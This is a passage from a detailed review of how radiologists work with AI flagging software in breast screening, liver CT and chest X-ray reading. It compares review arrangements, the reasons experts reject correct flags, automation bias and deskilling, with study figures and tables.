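| Flagged cases reviewed | 1,024 | 1,186 | 457 |
| Additional recalls | 22 | 48 | 24 |
| Additional cancers | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| Reviews per additional cancer | 79 | 108 | 46 |

The evidence that these cancers were additional is stronger than in PRAIM, because two radiologists had already decided not to recall the women. In routine use, the 11 cancers raised the total by 5%, from 238 to 249, with about 4% more reading. It is unclear from the study how much of the gain came from Mia, because the additional arbitrators read about 25,000 screens a year, twice as many as their colleagues, and might have found some of these cancers in an ordinary third reading. To find out, the clinic would have had to give them some unflagged cases as well.

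The threshold in routine use led to 729 more reviews and 24 more recalls than the simulated threshold, but only one more detected cancer.

The gain also fell from 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the extended pilot to 0.7 in routine use. The change of threshold probably does not explain the fall, since the simulated threshold, which was stricter than both, would still have found 11 of the pilot's 13 cancers. With so few cancers, the fall could be due to chance. Or arbitrators may decide better when they can see their colleagues' opinions. In the pilot they recalled 2.1% of the women they reviewed, and 59% of those recalled had cancer. Working alone, they recalled 4.0%, and only 23% of those had cancer.

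Some of the researchers worked for Kheiron, the company that made Mia. A later British evaluation, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), found a similar benefit with the same arrangement. People reviewed the cases that the AI flagged for recall but double reading had not recalled, and found 11 additional cancers among 10,889 women, about 1.0 per 1,000.

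Reviewing cases after double reading adds work for services that are often short of radiologists. The British researchers therefore modelled 17 ways of using the AI, and estimated that their main one could find 10.4% more cancers while cutting the workload by up to 31%. Such savings depend on who reviews the cases where the AI and the human reader disagree. Roy, Sossavi and Molière compare the strategies that services have tried in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, and warn that replacing the second reader with an algorithm may simply move the work to arbitration, as happened in Google's simulation with NHS data.

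### A specialist who advises the first reader

American radiologists usually read screening mammograms alone, so a flag may bring the only second opinion a woman gets. *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) reports on ASSURE, a study of a system from the company DeepHealth at 109 sites in four states. The women had digital breast tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a layered image of the breast.

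The software helped at two points. During the first reading, a detection aid drew boxes around suspicious areas and rated the examination on a four-level scale. If the radiologist did not recall a woman whose score was above a threshold, the system sent the examination to a breast imaging specialist chosen by the practice's leaders. A specialist who found the images suspicious discussed them with the original radiologist, who made the final decision.

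Specialists reviewed 16,763 of 208,891 examinations, or 8.0%. Radiologists found 5.58 cancers per 1,000 examinations under this system, up 21.6% from 4.59 per 1,000 in the 370,692 examinations before it. The recall rate rose from 10.6% to 11.1%, or about six more recalls for each additional cancer. Detection rose by a similar percentage among Black, Hispanic and white women, and among women with dense and non-dense breasts.

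This is a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have affected the result. The first period ran from September 2021 to May 2022 and the second from August to December 2022, after radiologists had two months to get used to the system. Louis and colleagues included only radiologists who had read enough examinations in both periods. Adjusting for the women's age, race and breast density, and for differences among radiologists, gave a slightly larger gain of 1.29 cancers per 1,000, but with an interval from 0.35 to 2.23. Louis and colleagues did not have enough follow-up to count interval cancers, so they could not say how many cancers the system still missed.

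The design does avoid self-selection, because the practices used the system on every suitable examination. The effect of self-selection can be large. RSNA's *Women Pay for AI to Boost Mammogram Findings* (2024) describes ten practices that offered women AI and a specialist review for a fee. Radiologists found 43% more cancers per woman among those who enrolled than among those who didn't. DeepHealth's researchers attributed only about half of that difference to the programme and the rest to higher-risk women being more likely to enrol.

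ASSURE's nine authors are all employees, shareholders or consultants of DeepHealth. The company's studies of cancer types are more reassuring than PRAIM's results. *Large-Scale Deployment of a Multistage AI-Driven Workflow* (Louis, Ng and colleagues, 2025) found that 67.7% of cancers were invasive before the system was introduced and 67.5% with it, so the share of early non-invasive cancers barely changed. The non-invasive share was already much higher than in PRAIM's control group, where 81.6% of cancers were invasive.

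### How much of the gain came from the review

ASSURE introduced the detection aid and the specialist review together, and Louis and colleagues say they could not separate the effects of the two. If the review accounted for all of the roughly 207 additional cancers detected, specialists would have found one for every 81 examinations they reviewed. If the aid accounted for some of those cancers, specialists reviewed more than 81 examinations for each additional cancer they found.

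*AI Driven Safeguard Review Process Helps Detect Aggressive Breast Cancers* (Kim, Holt and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence on the review, from an earlier deployment at one community practice. Of 40,532 examinations, the software flagged 2,296 that the first radiologist had not recalled. The specialist saw a possible miss in 130 of these, and 41 turned out to be cancers. The first readings had found 219 cancers, so the review added 19%, or 1.0 per 1,000 examinations. It found one cancer for every 56 examinations reviewed.

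Taken alone, this result suggests that a review could produce a gain as large as ASSURE's without the detection aid. But it does not apply directly to ASSURE, whose 16,763 reviews would have found about 299 cancers at the same rate, well above the 207 that the whole system seems to have added. ASSURE flagged a larger share of examinations, and the extra flags were probably less likely to lead to a cancer. The aid may also have helped ASSURE's first radiologists catch cancers that would otherwise have reached the specialist. Kim and colleagues do not say whether the first radiologists at the community practice had an AI aid.

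In an experiment that Louis and colleagues cite, radiologists caught 80.8% of cancers without the aid and 89.6% with it, a relative increase of 11%, with no increase in false alarms. If the same increase occurred in practice, the aid would account for about half of ASSURE's gain. But CAD did better in experiments than in clinics, and the same may be true of this aid. On this evidence, the review could account for anything from about half of the gain to nearly all of it.

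A follow-up published in Radiology in July 2026 examined which radiologists benefited from the same deployment. *Multistage AI-Driven Workflow Improves General Radiologist Screening Mammography Performance* (McCabe, Louis and colleagues, 2025), an earlier abstract of the work, compared 60 general radiologists with 35 who had completed specialist training in breast or women's imaging. The researchers adjusted for experience and the number of mammograms each radiologist read, and for patient factors such as the time since a woman's last mammogram.

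| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | Before | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| General radiologists | 3.76 | 4.99 |
| Breast imaging specialists | 4.47 | 4.76 |

The rise among general radiologists is statistically significant, but the rise among specialists is not. General radiologists' recall rate also rose, from 9.06% to 10.40%, or about 11 more recalls for each additional cancer detected. General radiologists read about 70% of US screening mammograms, according to the DeepHealth statement *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients* (Axente, 2026).

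If a specialist's review helps mainly by adding expertise that the first reader lacks, it would produce this pattern, because a general radiologist would get a more expert opinion and a specialist would get a peer's. But the detection aid could also help less specialised radiologists more, so the comparison does not show which part of the system mattered.

Hall (2026) reports two further concerns in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*. The researchers acknowledge that radiologists knew about the review, which may have changed whom they recalled. For example, a radiologist who expected a specialist to question a doubtful case might have recalled the woman straight away. Simone Schiaffino and Andrea Cozzi, who wrote an editorial on the study, doubted that the review was efficient. Their doubt is reasonable, given at least 81 reviews per additional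 cancer, although reading the other 92% of examinations a second time would have taken far more work.

### Checking finished reports in the background

In the arrangements described so far, the software takes part in the reading or the decision that follows. It can also run separately and check reports that radiologists have already written. A hospital in Shenyang, China, tried this in September and October 2025 with LiON, software that looks for tumours and other lesions in liver CT scans.

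The trial's registration, which Syfrah (2025) reproduces, sets out the procedure. As usual, a radiologist reported each scan and a senior colleague checked the report, without seeing any AI results. The software's results for the day's scans were ready the next day. Another senior radiologist then examined every case where the software and the report disagreed, and sent the difficult ones to a panel of experts. The panel could recommend further scans, surgery or a change of drug treatment.

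*AI safety net catches missed liver tumors* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results, which appeared in Nature Medicine. Among 10,333 patients, the check found 51 lesions that two radiologists had missed: the one who wrote the first report and the senior colleague who checked it. Of these lesions, 15 were malignant. Radiologists amended 37 reports, and 22 cases went to the panel or led to a change in treatment.

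The trial had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the patients did better as a result. The next scan might have revealed some of the lesions anyway. Yesil also doesn't say how many of the disagreements were false alarms, in which the report was right, so nobody can compare the number of false alarms for each of the 15 cancers found with the number in breast screening. These patients also had medical reasons for a scan, so cancer was probably much more common among them than among women attending screening.

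The same hospital is planning a randomised trial, according to Tundra Space's *Pragmatic RCT of AI-Assisted Reading for Malignant Hepatic Lesions on CE-CT*. It will test whether radiologists who read scans with AI help catch at least as many serious liver cancers as those who work in the usual way. The trial had not started recruiting when the listing appeared.

Software that checks readings in the background could also reduce the work at hospitals like the one in Stockholm described earlier, where a second radiologist re-read every emergency head scan. The second radiologist could re-read only the scans on which the software and the first radiologist disagreed, but would then have no chance of catching anything that both had missed.

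### The same reader or someone else

The breast screening results differ widely in how much work each additional cancer took.

| | Who looked again | Examinations reviewed | Reviews per additional cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PRAIM, Germany** | The same radiologist | 0.9% | At least 11 |
| **Routine use, Hungary** | An additional arbitrator | 7.4% | 108 |
| **One US practice** | A specialist | 5.7% | 56 |
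| **ASSURE, US** | A specialist | 8.0% | At least 81 |

These results don't show that the original reader is the best person to ask. PRAIM used a much stricter threshold than the other studies, so the images it flagged were more suspicious. With the strictest simulated threshold, the Hungarian figure falls from 108 to 46. PRAIM's alerts also came after only one reading, when more missed cancers remained, whereas the Hungarian arbitrators saw only cases that two colleagues had already read. A fair test would randomly assign flagged cases to the original reader or to someone else, and none of these studies did that.

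Whether the same radiologist or a colleague should take the second look probably depends on the type of mistake. Most errors in radiology are failures to notice something, and pointing to the spot may be enough to correct them. If the radiologist saw the spot and judged it harmless, they are more likely to repeat that judgement, while a colleague can judge it afresh. The gains among general radiologists suggest that skill matters too.

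Asking the original reader takes less time, because they already have the images open and need only another minute or so. A service could use both readers by prompting the original reader first and sending a second person only the alerts that the first rejects. In PRAIM, radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, so a second person would have had to review only 0.4% of the examinations.

A new reader is not fully independent either. The Hungarian arbitrators and the American specialists knew that a colleague had cleared each case, which could make them too relaxed, and that the software had flagged it, which could make them too suspicious. Mixing some unflagged cases into their list would hide both facts and show how many cancers an expert finds without a flag, but it would add to the work.

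### Before or after the report

A radiologist who is prompted within seconds, as in PRAIM, still remembers the case and can correct a mistake before the patient receives the result. But the software has to work inside the program that radiologists use to read images, and PRAIM's radiologists often switched to another program because it had better tools.

A later check does not interrupt the reading, and it lets one person review the flagged cases together. In screening, a short delay does little harm if the service holds the result until the check is done. The Hungarian clinic gave results before this check during its pilots, so it had to recall women it had already told were clear. In routine use, it waited for the additional arbitrator's decision before informing anyone.

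Waiting is harder in a hospital, where doctors may act on a report within hours. A next-day check may be soon enough for most liver tumours but too late for some brain haemorrhages. An amended report is useful only if it reaches the doctor who read the first one, and the patient may have gone home by then. An emergency department would therefore need either to run the check within minutes or to have someone responsible for contacting patients.

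### Who has the final word

The arrangements also differ in how many people have to agree before a flag changes a decision. In Hungary, the additional arbitrator could recall a woman without anyone else's agreement. In ASSURE, the specialist could only advise, so a flagged woman was recalled only if both the specialist and the original radiologist thought it necessary.

Each extra step loses some cancers along with the false alarms. Suppose a specialist recognises 80% of the cancers among the flagged cases, and the original radiologist accepts the specialist's advice on 85% of those. The system then catches 68% of the flagged cancers. If the review helps general radiologists because the specialist judges these images better, giving the original radiologist the final word could waste part of that advantage. But the original radiologist may know something about the patient that the specialist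 doesn't, such as an old injury that explains a shadow.

The number of steps also affects how readily people accept a flag. PRAIM's radiologists accepted 48% of their alerts, while the Hungarian arbitrators recalled 4% of the women they reviewed. PRAIM's alerts were more likely to be right, but accepting one was also a smaller commitment, since it only sent the case to a conference. About half of the accepted alerts did not lead to a recall, and only follow-up can show how many of those 536 women had cancer.

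## Why experts reject correct flags

Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 alerts that PRAIM's radiologists rejected were correct. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) could answer that question for Google's system in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* because they used mammograms that were several years old. They knew which women had since developed cancer and could check whether readers had dismissed a flag in any of those women's mammograms.

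### Arbitration in the NHS

The study covers 45,602 women from two London screening centres, mostly from 2016. Of these, 723 were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months of their mammograms. The original screen found 352 of the cancers, 136 were interval cancers, and the next round of screening, about three years later, found the other 235.

Warren and colleagues compared two ways of reading the same mammograms. In the human arm, they used the two original readers' recorded decisions. In the AI arm, they kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader with Google's system. They followed each centre's rule for arbitration, which covers only disagreements at one centre and every recall at the other. This produced 8,732 arbitrations across the two arms.

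Twenty-two NHS readers, working in pairs, decided these cases afresh. Each pair looked at the woman's mammogram and any mammograms from her previous screening. They then saw the original readers' notes or, in the AI arm, the first reader's notes and the boxes the system had drawn around suspicious areas. They did not see a score from the system.

In the table, a case counts as recalled before arbitration if either of its two readers, human or AI, recalled it.

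| | Cancers found at the original screen | Interval cancers | Next-round cancers | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human arm, before arbitration** | 100% | 15.4% | 12.8% | 91.3% |
| **Human arm, after arbitration** | 92.6% | 5.9% | 5.5% | 96.5% |
| **AI arm, before arbitration** | 99.1% | 32.4% | 34.0% | 88.2% |
| **AI arm, after arbitration** | 92.3% | 8.8% | 8.1% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the AI arm had picked up 124 of the 371 interval and next-round cancers, and the human arm 51. After arbitration, those numbers fell to 31 and 21. The AI arm was no worse than double reading overall and took an estimated 36–44% less reading time, even though arbitrations more than doubled at one centre. But Warren and colleagues conclude that the AI arm did not detect cancers earlier, which had seemed to be the system's main advantage.

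### The 93 rejected cancers

The arbitrators cleared 93 women with cancer whom the system had recalled. The original screen had found 13 of these cancers. Another 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers. For 84 of the women, experts who took no part in the arbitration had marked where the cancer was or where it would later appear.

| What the system had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
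| The cancer and at least one other place | 20 |
| One cancer but not another in the same woman | 4 |
| Only places without cancer | 36 |

Readers had good reason to reject the 36 flags in the last row, which pointed only to the wrong tissue.

False boxes may have distracted readers from some of the other flags. The 93 cases had an average of 1.27 false boxes, compared with 0.52 among all women with cancer. But part of this difference is automatic, since every case in the last row has at least one false box. Distraction also cannot explain the 24 cases in which only the cancer was marked.

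Earlier mammograms seem to have played a larger part. They were available for 75.3% of the 93 women, compared with 50.5% of all arbitrations in the AI arm. Readers reported that the earlier images changed their recall decision in 65.7% of the cases that had them (the paper also gives 71%). Since none of the 93 women was recalled, these changes must have been from recall to no recall. Taken literally, the answers mean that readers would have recalled about half of the 93 women if they had not seen the earlier images.

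Comparing an image with earlier ones is normally good practice, because an area that has looked the same for three years is usually harmless. But the comparison can mislead readers when a cancer grows very slowly. The system did not use earlier images, so readers could reasonably think they had information it lacked.

The readers also had general doubts about the system. In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 said they "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve thought it flagged too many calcifications, and twelve thought it was unreliable when earlier images existed. The complaint about calcifications is a concern because van Winkel and colleagues found hints that calcifications are common among the cancers that human readers miss.

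### What the arbitrators got right

Arbitration also removed most of the system's false alarms. The system flagged 3,124 women who did not have cancer, and the arbitrators cleared 2,307 of them (73.8%). They spared about 25 women an unnecessary recall for each woman with cancer they wrongly cleared.

These figures also suggest that many of the rejected cancers were hard to recognise. The system flagged about 105 of the 371 women with interval or next-round cancers, and the arbitrators rejected 80 of those flags, or 76%. They rejected almost the same share of false alarms, so they were about as likely to recall a flagged woman whose cancer the original screen had missed as a flagged healthy woman.

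The experts rejected only 13 of about 330 flags on cancers that the original screen had found. If they had generally distrusted the system, they would have rejected more of these, although the comparison is imperfect because a human reader had often recalled the same women. The study of women's previous mammograms showed that a future cancer may leave little or nothing to see, so a reader may be unable to confirm the flag without a different kind of test.

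### Giving the model too little weight

Readers may also reject a flag because they misjudge how much it should change their minds. Two of the economists who ran the fact-checking experiment described earlier have studied this in radiologists. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 patients. For each possible condition, the radiologists estimated its probability and said whether they would treat the patient or follow up.

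The radiologists read cases with or without a model's probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history. In one version of the experiment, 33 radiologists read every case under all four combinations, waiting at least two weeks before seeing the same case again. Accuracy here means agreement with the average opinion of five chest specialists.

The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the model's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the model was confident that a condition was absent, but fell when the model was unsure. Seeing the clinical history, which the model did not have, reduced their average error by 4%. A meta-analysis of a different task, *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, also found no significant improvement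 when radiologists had AI assistance.

To explain the result, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation for how radiologists combine the two sources of information:

log(final odds) = d × log(own odds) + b × log(strength of the model's evidence)

The odds are the probability that the patient has the condition divided by the probability that they don't. The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the model's output is in patients with the condition than in patients without it. Someone who weighed everything correctly would have b, the weight on the model's evidence, and d, the weight on their own reading, both equal to 1. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d. Giving the model less weight than one's own reading is called automation neglect.

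Suppose a radiologist thinks that a patient has a 20% chance of a collapsed lung, which is odds of 1 to 4. The model gives an output that is four times as likely in patients with a collapsed lung as in patients without one. If this is new information, the odds should become even, a 50% chance. With the estimated weights, the radiologist ends up at about 30%. A radiologist who acts only above 40% would therefore reject a flag that should have changed the decision.

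Automation neglect cannot explain why the model sometimes made radiologists perform worse, because someone who gives good evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to radiologists also treating the model's output as independent of what they have already seen, even though both come from the same X-ray.

For example, suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, and the model estimates a 30% chance for one of them. If the radiologist has already noticed the faint shadow that raised the model's estimate and put the chance at 50%, the model's figure may be a reason for less concern, even though it is well above average. In this middle range, radiologists tended to raise their estimates when they should have lowered them.

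If radiologists were shown flags, automation neglect would make them dismiss a strong flag on something they had overlooked, while double-counting would make them accept a weak flag on something they had already considered. But the radiologists in the experiment saw probabilities while they were reading, not flags afterward, and they may respond differently to a flag that contradicts a decision they have just made.

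### Differences between radiologists

These are averages, and radiologists vary widely. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 of the participants and measured each one's average error on a scale from 0 to 100. Without the model, these averages ranged from about 6 to 14 points. With its help, one radiologist's error fell by 1.4 points and another's rose by 1.3. Some of this spread is luck, but after allowing for that, error still fell by about 0.5 points for the half who benefited most and rose by about 0.4 for the other half.

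Years of experience, specialist training in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit from the model. The link between unaided skill and benefit was not statistically significant when Yu and colleagues measured the two on separate cases. If the same cases are used for both, the weakest radiologists appear to gain most, but a radiologist who happens to do badly on the unaided cases will look weak and then seem to improve even if the model has no effect.

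Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found a clearer pattern among all 227 radiologists by also considering how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Among equally accurate radiologists, those who judged their own accuracy better gained more from the model, and among those who judged it equally well, the less accurate gained more. Both effects are small, at 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points for a typical difference between radiologists, and the first lost statistical significance in several of Martin's checks.

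Radiologists differ just as much in ordinary work. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists at a large academic health system as it introduced software that flags blood clots in the lungs. Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the flags and others accepted nearly all.

Radiologists seem to reject flags for different reasons. Those who hovered over about a quarter of the alerts to see more detail agreed with 91% of the flags, while those who rarely hovered and those who hovered most both agreed with 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who rarely hovered were bypassing the software and those who hovered most were checking it closely. A hospital cannot tell which is happening from a radiologist's rejection rate alone.

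### Fractures that radiologists left out

A hospital in Budapest made fracture-detection software available to its radiologists but let them decide when to use it. Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues (2026), in *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, compared two weeks before the change with two weeks after it. Of the 567 fractures in the second period, the software detected 57 that were missing from the radiologists' reports, and the radiologists detected 37 that the software missed.

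Comparison with the earlier period shows that the software had helped little. Before radiologists had access to it, the researchers ran it on the stored images and found 63 fractures that the reports had missed, out of 621. After radiologists could use it, the reports missed 57 out of 567. Both shares round to 10.1%. The radiologists' overall sensitivity was 89% before and 90% after, a difference well within chance.

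Radiologists may not have rejected these 57 flags. Nobody recorded when they used the software, and some may never have looked at its results. Many of the flags probably marked second or third fractures in patients for whom the radiologist had reported another fracture, since radiologists missed every fracture in only about 20 of the 405 patients who had any. Missing an additional fracture can still matter, but it is less serious than sending a patient home without finding any of their fractures.

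### Judges who override a risk score

Unlike the Budapest radiologists, the judges that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied had the algorithm's advice when they made their decisions. For each defendant, a report gave scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. The law allowed judges to consider only those two risks.

A judge might override the recommendation just to release more people, which is not a prediction error. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. On average, the judges' overrides added 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, to the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again.

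The 10% of judges who did better than the algorithm overrode it about as often as the other judges, and for defendants with similar records. The better judges seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the other judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The other judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release. The two groups had similar years of experience.

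The NHS arbitrators also had earlier mammograms, which the system lacked, and some arbitrators may likewise have used them better than others.

Blame may also affect whether people take a system's advice. Albright, an economist, studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains that the judges' decisions changed even when the algorithm's predictions did not. Albright suggests that a recommendation gives judges some protection from blame if the decision turns out badly. If radiologists feel the same, a hospital could get them to accept more correct flags by making clear that nobody will be blamed for following one, but they would probably accept more false flags as well.

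### Fewer flags

In the earlier example of a strict and a loose threshold, reviewers accepted more of the correct flags when fewer flags were false. PRAIM fits this pattern, since its radiologists saw few alerts and accepted almost half of them. The NHS system drew few false boxes, averaging 0.12 per woman compared with 1.59 in an earlier British study of CAD, but arbitrators still rejected most of its flags on interval and next-round cancers.

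A stricter threshold would also remove some correct flags, probably including many on the faint cancers that human readers miss. Neither study varied the number of false flags while keeping the correct ones the same, so their results can't show how much acceptance would improve with fewer false flags.

### Marks and explanations

Marking the location can reveal something that a reader overlooked, as it did for 12 cancers in the spinal study, but it does not show whether a visible spot is dangerous. The lung-clot software showed radiologists the key image with a heat map over the suspicious area, and they still rejected 30% of its flags in the first year.

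Warren and colleagues suggest showing more information, such as the type of abnormality and the system's confidence in each box. They did not test this, and the chest X-ray experiment gives some reason to doubt that it would help. Radiologists in that experiment saw a probability for each condition but gave it too little weight, and they did worse when the probability was in the middle of the range.

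Warren and colleagues also propose building earlier mammograms into the model. This looks more promising because readers could no longer reject a flag on the grounds that the system had not seen the earlier images. The system might also learn to raise fewer false alarms on areas that have not changed.

### Feedback on rejected flags

Radiologists might accept more correct flags if they learned which of their past rejections were wrong. With the lung-clot software, the rejection rate fell from 30% in the first year to 12% in the second. The radiologists may have learned from seeing how flagged cases turned out, or they may have started to defer to the software. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot tell which, because they have no independent record of who was right.

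Showing experts worked examples before they start does not seem to be enough to stop them from rejecting correct flags. The NHS readers studied 100 cases with the system's decision and the true answer, and the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment saw 50 examples of the model's output. Paying some of those radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference either.

Feedback could even make rejection more common. The NHS arbitrators rejected 2,400 of the system's recalls, and 96% of those women did not have cancer. A reader who received only this figure would conclude that rejecting flags is nearly always right. More useful feedback would show readers the cancers they missed by rejecting a correctly placed flag, together with similar-looking false alarms. In screening, though, such feedback could take three years to arrive.

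### Another reviewer

Rejected flags could also go to a second person, though the NHS arbitrators already worked in pairs, so two people had agreed to reject the flag for each of the 93 cancers. Because they decided together, one may have persuaded the other, and two separate opinions might have caught more of these cancers.

A further review would take a lot of work for each cancer it caught. Among the 2,400 rejected recalls, the system had correctly marked at least one cancer in 48 women. If a new reviewer accepted a quarter of those flags, roughly the share of interval and next-round cancers that the arbitrators accepted, the review would catch 12 cancers, or one for every 200 cases reviewed. That is nearly twice as many reviews per cancer as the Hungarian clinic needed in routine use.

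A better reviewer could improve on this, but seniority is a poor way to choose one. Experience did not predict which radiologists gained from AI or which judges were right to override it. A hospital with enough cases per reader would do better to choose reviewers by how often their past rejections were correct.

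## Over-reliance and loss of skill

If a hospital persuades its readers to accept more flags, they may accept flags that are wrong, or look less carefully at cases that the software has not flagged. Researchers call both automation bias, which means following a system's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should have prevailed. Readers who work with the software for a long time may also get worse at working without it, which researchers call deskilling.

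### Accepting wrong flags

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram, they saw a category that they believed an AI system had suggested. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
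|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures probably overstate the danger in a clinic. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the experiment had no unaided readings for comparison, so the radiologists might have got some of the 12 wrong anyway. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the system was only a simulation. A wrong grade also doesn't always lead to a wrong decision, since two neighbouring categories can both mean that the woman needs no further tests. The suggestions most like false flags were categories that were too high, and inexperienced radiologists followed these more than the other two groups did.

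Later experiments did include unaided readings. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 scans of the brain's arteries, including some with false marks from AI software. The least experienced readers rated the falsely marked scans as clear in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. The most experienced readers rated these scans as clear in 19 of 30 readings either way.

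AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment, led by the Milan radiologist Filippo Pesapane, in which experience gave less protection. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's suggestions by one category. When radiologists saw a shifted suggestion before reaching a decision, they followed it 36.1% of the time. The rate was 41.7% for the least experienced and 30.0% for the most experienced, though each group had only two people.

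An AI system's wrong marks can coincide with better decisions by readers. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, gave ten NHS screening readers 60 mammograms, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial system's marks. The system had wrongly marked the mammograms of 14 healthy women. The readers' median specificity for these women was 21% without the marks and 39% with them.

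One possible reason is that each AI mark came with a score out of 100, and a low score may have reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman's mammogram on which the AI's three marks scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall without AI, but only two did so with it.

Readers may also be more sceptical of software than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists gave a second reading of mammograms from 220 women. They could see the marks of the first reader, which was either an AI system or one of five other radiologists. After adjusting for whether the first reading was right, the second readers' odds of a correct decision were about twice as high when the first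 reading came from AI, mainly because they rejected more of the AI's false alarms. They also corrected more mistakes when they knew whether the first reader was a person or AI.

But the AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot. The second readers rejected 63% of its false marks on large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those on harmless masses. Their scepticism also did not make up for the number of false alarms, as final decisions were correct 80.8% of the time when AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did. The second readers let stand 201 of the 394 false alarms from AI and human first readers combined.

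Even sceptical readers accept many wrong flags, especially plausible ones. In screening, a later step such as PRAIM's consensus conference can limit the harm.

Fear of a lawsuit could make radiologists accept more flags. If a radiologist rejects a flag and the patient turns out to have cancer, there will be a record that the software had pointed it out. Accepting a wrong flag usually causes only an unnecessary test, which is less likely to lead to a lawsuit. The bail judges in Albright's study seem to have responded to a similar incentive. A hospital must record every rejected flag to learn from them, but doing so may add to this pressure.

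### When the software flags nothing

The opposite mistake is to assume a case is fine because the software didn't flag it. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist in a busy session who sees that the software has found nothing, quickly signs the report and misses a small tumour.

Taib and colleagues tested this directly with 60 mammograms that included 14 cancers the AI system had missed. Readers' median sensitivity for these cancers was 71% without AI (about ten of the 14) and 39% with it (five or six). The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, and they had seen the same images six weeks before reading them with AI, which should have helped them if it had any effect.

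Eye-tracking suggests that the readers searched less actively with AI. They fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second when they read these cancers with it, compared with 0.47 without it. This difference is small and may not explain such a large drop in sensitivity. But another eye-tracking study, in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, also suggests that AI narrows the search. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast. RSNA reports that they were more accurate overall with AI. Focusing on flagged areas can therefore help radiologists find a cancer the system has marked, but it can also make them more likely to miss one it hasn't.

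We can't tell from Taib's experiment how large the effect would be in a clinic. Nearly a quarter of the cases were cancers that the system had missed, far more than in ordinary screening. Readers who hardly ever see the system miss a cancer might trust it even more. But they might also take more care with real patients than with a test set.

The Dutch screening study allows a rough estimate of the effect of over-reliance. Radiologists caught 67 cancers that the AI missed, and the AI caught 77 that radiologists missed. If working with AI made radiologists miss more of the first group, in the same proportion as Taib's readers, they would miss about 30 of the 67. To make up for that, they would have to accept the AI's flags on about two in five of the 77 that only the AI caught. The NHS arbitrators accepted only about a quarter of the flags on cancers that the original screen had missed. An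 AI that catches many cancers radiologists miss could therefore fail to increase the total number found.

This calculation applies to systems that show marks during the reading. If the software shows marks only after the reader has decided, the absence of a mark cannot change that decision.

### PRAIM's "normal" tag

The software in PRAIM delayed its alerts, but it showed radiologists its "normal" tag before they opened the images. They could even open a list of only the examinations tagged normal and read them one after another.

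Eisemann and colleagues report that radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those the software had not classified. This difference does not show that the tag made them careless, because the software tags the images that look least suspicious, which radiologists would probably read quickly anyway. Nobody could measure reading times in the group without the software.

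The radiologists' findings in the tagged examinations are more useful. The software also scored the images in the control group, so we can compare similar cases.

| Examinations tagged "normal" | Read with the software | Read without it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Recalls | 1,905 (12.3 per 1,000) | 1,162 (10.8 per 1,000) |
| Biopsies | 82 (5.3 per 10,000) | 86 (8.0 per 10,000) |
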